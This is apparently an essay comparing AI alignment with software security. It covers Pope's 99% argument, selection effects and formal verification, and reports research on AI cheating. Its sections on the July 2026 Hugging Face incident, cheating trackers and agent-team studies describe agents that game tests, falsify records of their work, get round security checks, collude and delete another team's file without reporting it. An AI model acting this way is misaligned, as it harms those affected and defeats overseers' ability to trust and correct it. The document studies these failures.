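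Another possibility is to accept an AI's work only when it comes with a proof that a separate program can check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding teams to build security-critical software this way, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the AI that wrote the proof was trying to deceive people.

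This could make a lot of AI-written software safer. But it protects people only from harms that the specification rules out, and an AI with bad goals could look for harmful programs that satisfy the specification, much as reward hacking exploits a badly designed test. Many useful tasks also have no specification. For example, nobody can write a theorem whose proof would show that medical or political advice is in the user's interest.

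Developers might instead try to prove something about the AI itself. Keystone, one of the teams the agency funds, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Donaldson, a member of the team, likes this target because it has an unusually clean specification. A model's next word, or piece of a word, depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and the text so far through a definite formula, which the software should compute correctly.

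Such a proof could rule out one customer's data leaking to another, but it takes the model's weights as given, so it would also hold for a model that had learned to lie in training. Proving that a model is aligned would require a theorem about the behaviour its weights produce, which would need a precise definition of good behaviour.

elspood raises a more general objection, which is that the halting problem puts a certain standard of proof out of reach. The halting problem is a famous result that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. It does not prevent people from proving things about particular programs, as seL4 and xv6 show. But human programmers wrote those kernels in small functions with understandable purposes, and the proofs follow that structure. Nobody wrote the weights of a language model, and researchers would first have to find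 some comparable structure in them.

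## Whether alignment has an adversary

Structural fixes are valuable in software because they keep working whatever an attacker tries next. Alignment may not need fixes that strict if nothing is trying to defeat it. Pope (2023) argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that alignment usually has no such adversary. He was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky called it nearly certain that AI would end humanity, and he put the chance at about 5%.

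### The 99% argument

Suppose criminals know 100 ways to break into online bank accounts, and a bank blocks 99 of them. If each criminal picks a method at random, 1% of attempts succeed. The successful criminals then share or sell their method, everyone switches to it, and soon nearly every attempt succeeds. More generally, Pope argued that a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none.

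Pope thought that training an AI to have good values was different. Developers train a neural network by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its score. If a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method. The method should work as well the next time, and he considered it very close to a full solution.

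He also expected developers to improve on 99% fairly easily, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two of them are is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. But the three runs would have to fail independently. If a mistake in their shared training data causes the misalignment, all three models will probably have it, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

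Pope accepted that a model faces adversaries once it is on sale, because some users will try to trick it into breaking its rules. But ChatGPT was not itself an adversary, since it did not steer ordinary conversations towards the tricks that would defeat its training. Pope wrote that enough pain or exhaustion could make any decent person behave badly, but that decent people try to stay out of such situations. An AI with good values could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it, even if it is not immune to all of them. If so, researchers do not have to solve the problem of adversarial examples before they can align an AI.

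### What the two sides dispute

One commenter on the essay agreed that training is not an adversary but pointed out that the system it produces may be able to reason about its overseers. Training searches for a program that scores well on a chosen objective and dataset, and whether that program is hostile depends mostly on those choices. So developers need the security mindset when they decide what to train for, even though they have no adversary yet.

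Pope and the reader agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. Pope had said in the essay that he and Yudkowsky both wanted to avoid creating one, but that Yudkowsky thought this was much harder than he did. Pope and the reader still disagreed about how many of the objectives and datasets that developers might plausibly choose would produce a misaligned system. The reader thought most objectives would, making aligned AI a narrow target. Pope thought that training on huge amounts of human text had already made models much better at inferring what people want from limited instructions.

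They also disagreed about how much a developer has to foresee. Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of training gone wrong. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat, which led them to nourishing food until someone invented a dessert that satisfied the taste better than anything in nature. Pope answered that people come to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He added that this is not easy, since developers often don't fully understand the reward systems they use.

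A commenter asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function. Pope replied that he was only denying that the example showed a deep problem with training, not proposing a method. His rule is sound, but to follow it developers must recognise every bad action they might reward. The airline in the rebooking example, for instance, unintentionally rewarded passengers for boarding and then changing their tickets.

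### Loopholes without malice

An AI can find such a gap by pursuing its reward, without wanting to harm anyone. Arbital gives the example of a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it sees and hears would do science and make art. Discovering a pattern in data makes the data easier to compress, and science discovers patterns. But the AI could earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts endless strings of zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted strings look random, so the AI can't compress them until it has the key, which lets it shrink them to almost nothing.

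Arbital explains why designing an objective is logically similar to designing a cipher. Engineers building a bridge need to find one design that stands up, while those building a cipher need a design that resists every attack an opponent can think of. Similarly, someone who expects an objective to produce a particular result is also claiming that every alternative scores lower.

| Task | What the designer must find |
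|---|---|
| Bridge | A design that stands |
| Cipher | A design such that, for every attack, the attack fails |
| Objective for a powerful optimiser | An objective such that, for every unintended outcome, the score is lower than for the intended one |

Ciphers and objectives are hard to get right because of the word "every", which appears in the last row even though nobody there is malicious. In practice, "every" covers only the outcomes an AI can find. A weak AI would never come up with encrypting zeros, so the same objective might work well for years and then fail with a more capable system.

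The last row describes an AI that maximises its score, as AIXI does by definition. Researchers disagree about whether this also describes trained neural networks. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that valued human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work but did not think the objection refuted it. He thought a reward changes how a system thinks and does not necessarily become its goal.

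More broadly, he said, computer security researchers can usually show that an attack works, while people in alignment often disagree about what a demonstration proves. Some researchers had worried that a self-reinforcing pattern could take hold during training and redirect it for its own ends. Someone built an example with 16 dimensions (adjustable numbers) in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, someone else tried 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that the problem is less common in larger networks. Neither experiment settled the matter, because real networks have billions of dimensions.

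### Useful and secure

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) described how a project to build something useful can turn into a security problem. In most engineering, people who understand the parts well can build something that works, and a badly made product just breaks. A badly made AI might instead pursue the wrong goal with great skill. Pace compared such an AI to a bridge that looks for its own structural weaknesses and hides them from the engineers until it can collapse all at once.

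His other example was a prison whose inmates do maintenance work. The staff install a camera in one office, reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but prisoners who were digging a tunnel in that office move to the one next door. The camera makes the prisoners more useful without making the prison more secure. A developer who can read part of an AI's reasoning may be in the same position, although the comparison assumes the AI already wants to escape.

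Commenters on the essay questioned that assumption. One attributed to Yudkowsky the view that nobody should ever build a powerful adversary, and that most of the difficulty lies in avoiding it. On this account, developers need the security mindset because powerful optimisation finds strange loopholes, and handling those loopholes badly may produce an adversary.

Another, more optimistic commenter thought developers would need very low failure rates even with nothing working against them, because a random failure could produce an adversary that would then resist correction. This seems to be the most accurate description of the disagreement between Pope and his critics. Developers need not face an adversary while they are choosing how to train a model, but they may face one afterwards if they choose badly.

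### What a 1% failure rate means

Pope's 99% figure refers to training methods, but people also apply such figures to a model's individual actions. The difference matters a great deal if, for example, a company's AI carries out a million actions.

If each of a million actions has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 10,000 will fail, and the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. The company can estimate the failure rate from a sample and plan for the failures, as a shop plans for breakages.

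Now suppose that the AI considers several ways of doing each task and chooses the one with the highest score. One way in 100 contains a loophole that scores better than honest work. If the AI considers *n* ways, the chance that at least one of them contains a loophole is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

and if there is one, the AI takes it.

| Ways considered for each action | Share of actions that use a loophole | Failures in a million actions |
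|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 96,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 634,000 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 993,000 |

Loopholes are equally common in every row, and the AI has no hostile intentions in any of them. Failures rise because the AI searches harder. To bring failures back to 1% for an AI that considers 100 ways, developers would have to make loopholes about 100 times rarer. Alternatively, they could correct the score so that loopholes scored no better than honest work. A longer search would then not make the AI more likely to choose one.

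If the training run in Pope's argument has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned model, there is a 99% chance that none of the million actions comes from a misaligned model and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of actions from a misaligned model is 10,000, the same as for independent failures, but the actual number is always zero or a million. A misaligned model may do most of its work well, so the company can't necessarily tell from a sample of actions whether its model is misaligned.

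Pope is right that the 1% chance of misalignment does not grow as the model carries out more actions. But the chance of at least one misaligned model grows with the number of training runs, and reaches 63% across 100 independent runs by different companies or over several generations of models.

The way developers choose among models can also raise the risk. Suppose a company trains 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, and releases the one that does best on its tests. If a misaligned model would always do best because it games the tests, the company has an 18% chance of releasing one. Pace quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano making a similar point about training. A system that wanted influence would have a good reason to perform well in training, so selecting for performance would not remove it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce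 such a system.

The weakness in the 99% argument is therefore that a training method could become less reliable without any attacker, if developers kept selecting models with a test that misaligned models pass more easily than aligned ones. In the example, picking the best of 20 models raises the failure rate from 1% to 18%. Selecting with a test that misaligned models pass less easily would lower the rate.

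### How trained models fail

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats a misaligned AI as an adversary by definition. It groups risks partly by who has bad intentions. The adversary is the user in cases of misuse and the AI in cases of misalignment, where the AI causes harm although it knows its developer would object. If an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, the plan counts this as a mistake with no adversary.

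Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work about as well against an AI's mistakes as against human ones. For misalignment, they want a second line of defence from computer security, where the developer treats the AI as an employee who cannot be trusted. Their definition of misalignment uses "know" very broadly, to include even a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. The definition determines which models count as misaligned, but not how often developers will produce one.

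Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is high when the model makes the same mistake every time, and variance, which is high when its mistakes are scattered. If the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.08, then 80% of the error comes from variance. An adversary's errors would be mostly bias, because an adversary has to keep working towards the same goal.

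The tests covered science, programming and safety, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the inconsistency, but people usually can't do this with real-world actions because those may be impossible to undo.

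Their result supports Pope, with an important exception. The researchers believed that their tasks had no serious gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. A model that has found a loophole earns more reward by exploiting it consistently.

It is also unclear whether a model that learns to exploit loopholes becomes hostile in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two OpenAI models that had learned to reward hack and both scored 0% on the main test for broader misalignment. But in one, a version of GPT-4o, an internal feature that the researchers associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model. Reward hacking may have pushed the model slightly towards worse behaviour that the test did not bring out, or the extra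 activity may have had no practical effect.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face provides much more evidence about how models behave when a rule keeps them from getting a high score. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

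In OpenAI's hacking test, each agent had to break into a program through one particular vulnerability, and the instructions ruled out other routes. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

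The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had reached the answer by a forbidden route. Most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers.

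This was reward hacking, which can be explained without supposing that the agents hated people. They were still adversaries of Hugging Face and of the scorer they imagined, because they searched for flaws and adapted to defences. They also worked around automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI when the checks blocked them.

The agents also shared what they discovered with each other, as the bank robbers in the 99% example do. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the others. But of the 533 active in the group during the attack, more than 90% joined in. An estimate that assumed the agents would fail independently would have been badly wrong, because one agent's success made it easier for hundreds of others to misbehave.

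Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain situations, which might be the reason.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. In the records they searched, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

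The evidence that the agents worked against their human overseers is weaker. Many wanted to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful trials of falsification. When the agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. They very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. But human investigators would read the same records, so a falsified record meant for the scorer could have misled the investigators too.

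In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thought the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A reader suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information happened to help. The two views are compatible, because the agents targeted a scorer that they thought stood in their way, and in a test graded by people they might have targeted the people.

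According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so the incident is less representative of the models customers use. But about 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had switched off some of that model's safeguards for the test.

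The incident undermines the idea that only users will look for ways round a model's restrictions. It does not show how hard it would have been to train a better-behaved model, which is what Pope and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training. If OpenAI had been rewarding agents for similar cheating without noticing, Pope could say that the company broke his rule against rewarding bad actions, and his critics could answer that this shows how hard the rule is to follow.

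The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

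## Whether more capability brings more misalignment

New software functions tend to bring new vulnerabilities even when developers are careful and in no hurry. If gains in AI capability brought misalignment in the same way, alignment would tend to fall behind no matter how good developers' incentives were.

### Why functions cost security

A new feature needs new code, and new code contains mistakes. At the rate Vander Stoep estimated for Android's C and C++ code, a feature of 20,000 lines would add about 20 memory-safety vulnerabilities.

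Functions also interact. The airline that let passengers rebook after boarding had one function for changing tickets and another for boarding passengers. Each worked properly, and the vulnerability lay in the combination. A program with *n* functions has

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Suppose one function in ten contains a flaw of its own, and one pair in 100 produces a flaw when people use the two together.

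| Functions | Flaws within functions | Possible pairs | Flaws between functions | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 45 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 190 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 4 | 780 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| 80 | 8 | 3,160 | 31.6 | 39.6 |

A program with eight times as many functions has 27 times as many flaws. At that size, most of the flaws are in how functions interact, so a programmer who tests each function separately will not find them.

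Designers can avoid much of this growth by keeping functions apart. If each function can affect only six others, 80 functions have 240 pairs that can interact instead of 3,160, and the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of functions. Microkernels such as seL4 enforce this kind of separation.

Better tools also reduce the number of flaws. At the rate Vander Stoep reports for Rust, a million lines would contain about as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as 200 lines of C++. How much a new function weakens security therefore depends heavily on how developers build it.

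### Whether scale makes models sturdier

Pope argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that machine learning does not follow the software pattern. Neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a program. A language model computes in a series of layers, and swapping two neighbouring layers barely harms its performance. Researchers can also train a model on a task, record how its weights changed, and add those changes to another copy to give it the same skill. They can join parts of different models without retraining them.

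Small mistakes are much more likely to ruin security software. A website normally adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. Pope pointed out that adding the salt after hashing would make the salt nearly useless.

He also observed that doubling a model's size and changing nothing else usually works. Larger models learn faster and are more robust. Developers do not write separate code for each new ability, so the count of pairs does not obviously apply to a neural network.

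The trouble with this argument is that nobody chose those changes to do harm. A system can tolerate nearly every random change and still fail under a carefully chosen one. Consider a very simple image classifier that multiplies each of *d* numbers in an image by either *w* or −*w* and adds up the results. If someone moves every number up or down by a small amount ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about

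εw√d

If an adversary chooses each direction so that all the changes push the same way, the total shifts by

εwd

which is √d times as much. For the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, the chosen change is about 55 times as powerful as a random one of the same size. For an image with a million numbers, it is 1,000 times as powerful. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this helps explain how a barely visible change could turn Carlini's cat into guacamole.

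Tolerance can also hide faults. One wrong character often stops a program from running, so the programmer knows something is wrong, but a model with a fault may keep producing fluent answers.

Pope's examples mostly concern whether a model still performs well, but a model could keep its skills through all these changes and still become less honest. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' safety test scores with their general capability. Some safety scores, including one for truthfulness, rose closely with capability, so a developer could have reported progress on safety without doing any safety work. Other scores did not improve with capability, and more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Those models mostly answered questions, whereas more recent tests measure what models do when they carry out tasks.

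### How often models cheat

An early comparison suggested that more capable models cheat more. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. Its successor, o3, never won fairly and hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

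Later evidence from many more models does not show a steady rise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined models' behaviour in hacking tests where each model had to find a hidden string of letters and numbers without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

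Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides similar evidence. Its test of reward hacking gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

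The results below come from Gray Swan's tracker and two news reports on it, one by Faisal and one by InternetUA (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
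| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models on sale, and it cheated least. If capability by itself produced cheating, it should have cheated more than most. Cheating varies widely between developers and among Google's own models, which fits AISI's view that training matters.

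However, the table includes only models that developers chose to release, so it leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it misbehaved in tests. A tracker of released models can show that developers are able to sell a capable model that rarely cheats, but not how much misbehaviour they had to remove first or how many models they abandoned.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, while an earlier audit of similar tasks found it in 3.4%. Telling models not to cheat, listing the forbidden methods and threatening them with failure cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the prompts meant to stop them, and others switched from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system.

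Gray Swan's 0.8% is an average over 25 very different scenarios. A model would get that score if it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating much more often than 0.8% of the time.

A falling rate of cheating may not mean less harm, either. Suppose a company's agents cheat in 8% of 100,000 tasks one year, and in 0.8% of two million tasks the next. The number of cases of cheating has doubled, from 8,000 to 16,000. AISI adds that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage. In one of its own tests, which was misconfigured and impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and got no further. A weaker model might have been just as willing to cheat but not known how to try this.

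More capable models therefore seem to have more ways to misbehave, but how often they do seems to depend largely on their training. This is better news for alignment than the history of software security would suggest, though developers have more to get right with each increase in capability.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The closest parallel to a flaw between two functions is a group of AI agents that behave worse together than any of them does alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

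Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's code, with each entry labeled by whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record.

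| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate of 44% is much higher than its 7% when working alone, probably because agents were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in a team with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

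Labelling a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, much as criminals can still use a published exploit after its first user goes to prison.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, so only 768 of the 32,640 possible pairs were linked. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. In the next round 11% of the other 191 agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did, or about 57 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because cheating neighbours were no longer randomly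 assigned after the first round.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When the honest agents in the networks warned their neighbours about the faulty test, only 12% cheated by the end. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already described it as acceptable.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unknown how often a first cheat appears among a real company's agents.

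These agents had the same weights alone and in teams. A developer who tested Luna by itself would have measured 7%, which was off by a factor of more than ten for some of the teams.

### Teams that let safety slip

A team can also do worse than a single agent even when none of the agents cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

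The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because no program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The budget of $1,000 per patient tested was enough to treat 14 patients, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient tested.

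Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Each programmer dealt only with the manager, so only 8 of the 36 possible pairs of agents interacted. A second task was to recommend news articles, the most popular of which were mostly misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's.

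| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had by far the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. A reader would conclude from the sepsis results alone that capability makes teams less safe, but might conclude the reverse from the news results alone.

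On sepsis, teams seem to have done worse mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it would let patients die, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. The difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and the same explanation worked less well for news.

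The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, one programmer with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to about the level of a single agent. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when the alternative is letting patients die. But the agents were also told to keep costs low, so a team that saved money was following part of its instructions. The result is better evidence that behaviour changes in a team than that teams are misaligned in some deeper way.

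Teams also do badly when each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026), agents had to share resources such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Across 77 scenarios, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, even if the agents could talk to each other. The group may therefore suffer even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its own user.

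### Whether anyone can measure the lag

Saying that alignment is a year behind capabilities requires measuring both. The best-known measure of capability is METR's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes.

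*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, each year.

That trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

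*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that test scores usually show how models rank but not how far apart they are.

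Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Alignment has no measure even this good, but it is possible to sketch one. Suppose a model cheats at a steady rate of *r* times per hour of work, measured in human time. The chance that it finishes a task of *t* hours without cheating is

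e^(−rt)

Being honest half the time is far too low a standard, so suppose that people want a model to be honest on 99% of tasks. If the model cheats r times per hour on average, the longest task that meets this standard is about 0.01/r hours. This length could be called the model's honest horizon. A model that cheats once every 500 hours has an honest horizon of 5 hours.

If the same model has a time horizon of 40 hours, capability is ahead of alignment by a factor of eight, or three doublings. Capability would have passed the 5-hour mark about 11 months earlier, so alignment would be about 11 months behind. To stop the lag from growing, developers would have to halve the rate of cheating every 3.6 months.

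However, the lag depends on the standard people choose. If they wanted 99.9% instead, the honest horizon would be half an hour and the lag would be about 23 months. Making the standard ten times as strict adds a year to the lag, even though the model is the same. Security has the same difficulty, because "reasonably safe against attack" is also a matter of judgement, but security researchers can at least date an attack and the fix that stopped it.

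A real measure would also have to weight cheats by severity, since a deleted file and a sabotaged experiment would count equally here. It would need a standard setting, including the other agents a model works with, because Luna's rate ranged from zero to 100% across the conditions in Vaid's experiments. The test questions would have to stay secret, as Gray Swan's do, to keep them out of training data.

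The hardest part is knowing when a model has cheated. AISI found that models, when asked about their own cheating, called it wrong less than half the time, and that they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another model to look for cheating and treats the rates it finds as minimums. A misaligned model can appear aligned by behaving well during tests, whereas a weak model generally cannot appear more capable than it is without cheating. Errors in measuring alignment are therefore likely to make the lag look shorter than it is.

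AI does not yet help much with designing better tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its staff found none of those evaluations useful.

Undetected cheating also distorts measurements of capability. According to AISI, it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Kouremetis's tests, models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating.

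## What a failure costs and whether it can be repaired

Even if we could measure an alignment lag exactly, we could not predict from its length how much harm it would do. The harm from insecure software has mostly been bearable.

### Why people put up with insecure software

In his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko wrote that breaches were increasing, but that the world was doing remarkably well and had suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes people kept predicting. He concluded that security mattered less than the warnings implied. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier, who has spent much of his career giving such warnings, called the essay worth reading.

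Much of Odlyzko's evidence is about precautions that organisations chose not to take. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that experts had taught the standard defences for decades and that these would have stopped most of the damaging attacks. Organisations did not use them because a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" seemed remote from their daily work, where the real problems were ordinary crime and mistakes.

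They dealt with those problems by adapting methods from the physical world, which Odlyzko called a "chewing gum and baling wire" approach. A bank, for example, can investigate a suspicious transfer and sometimes reverse it, even if it never finds the flaw the thief used. According to AcaWiki's short summary of his essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*, he thought general resilience helps most in a major disaster. A hospital that can work from paper records can cope with a computer attack or a flood, while better software helps only with the attack.

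The largest known losses mostly support him. In 2017 the NotPetya worm spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. It was lucky, though, because the worm had wiped every copy of a directory that Maersk needed to rebuild its network, except one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

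The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That was about 0.3% to 0.6% of national output, much less than the economy grows in a typical year.

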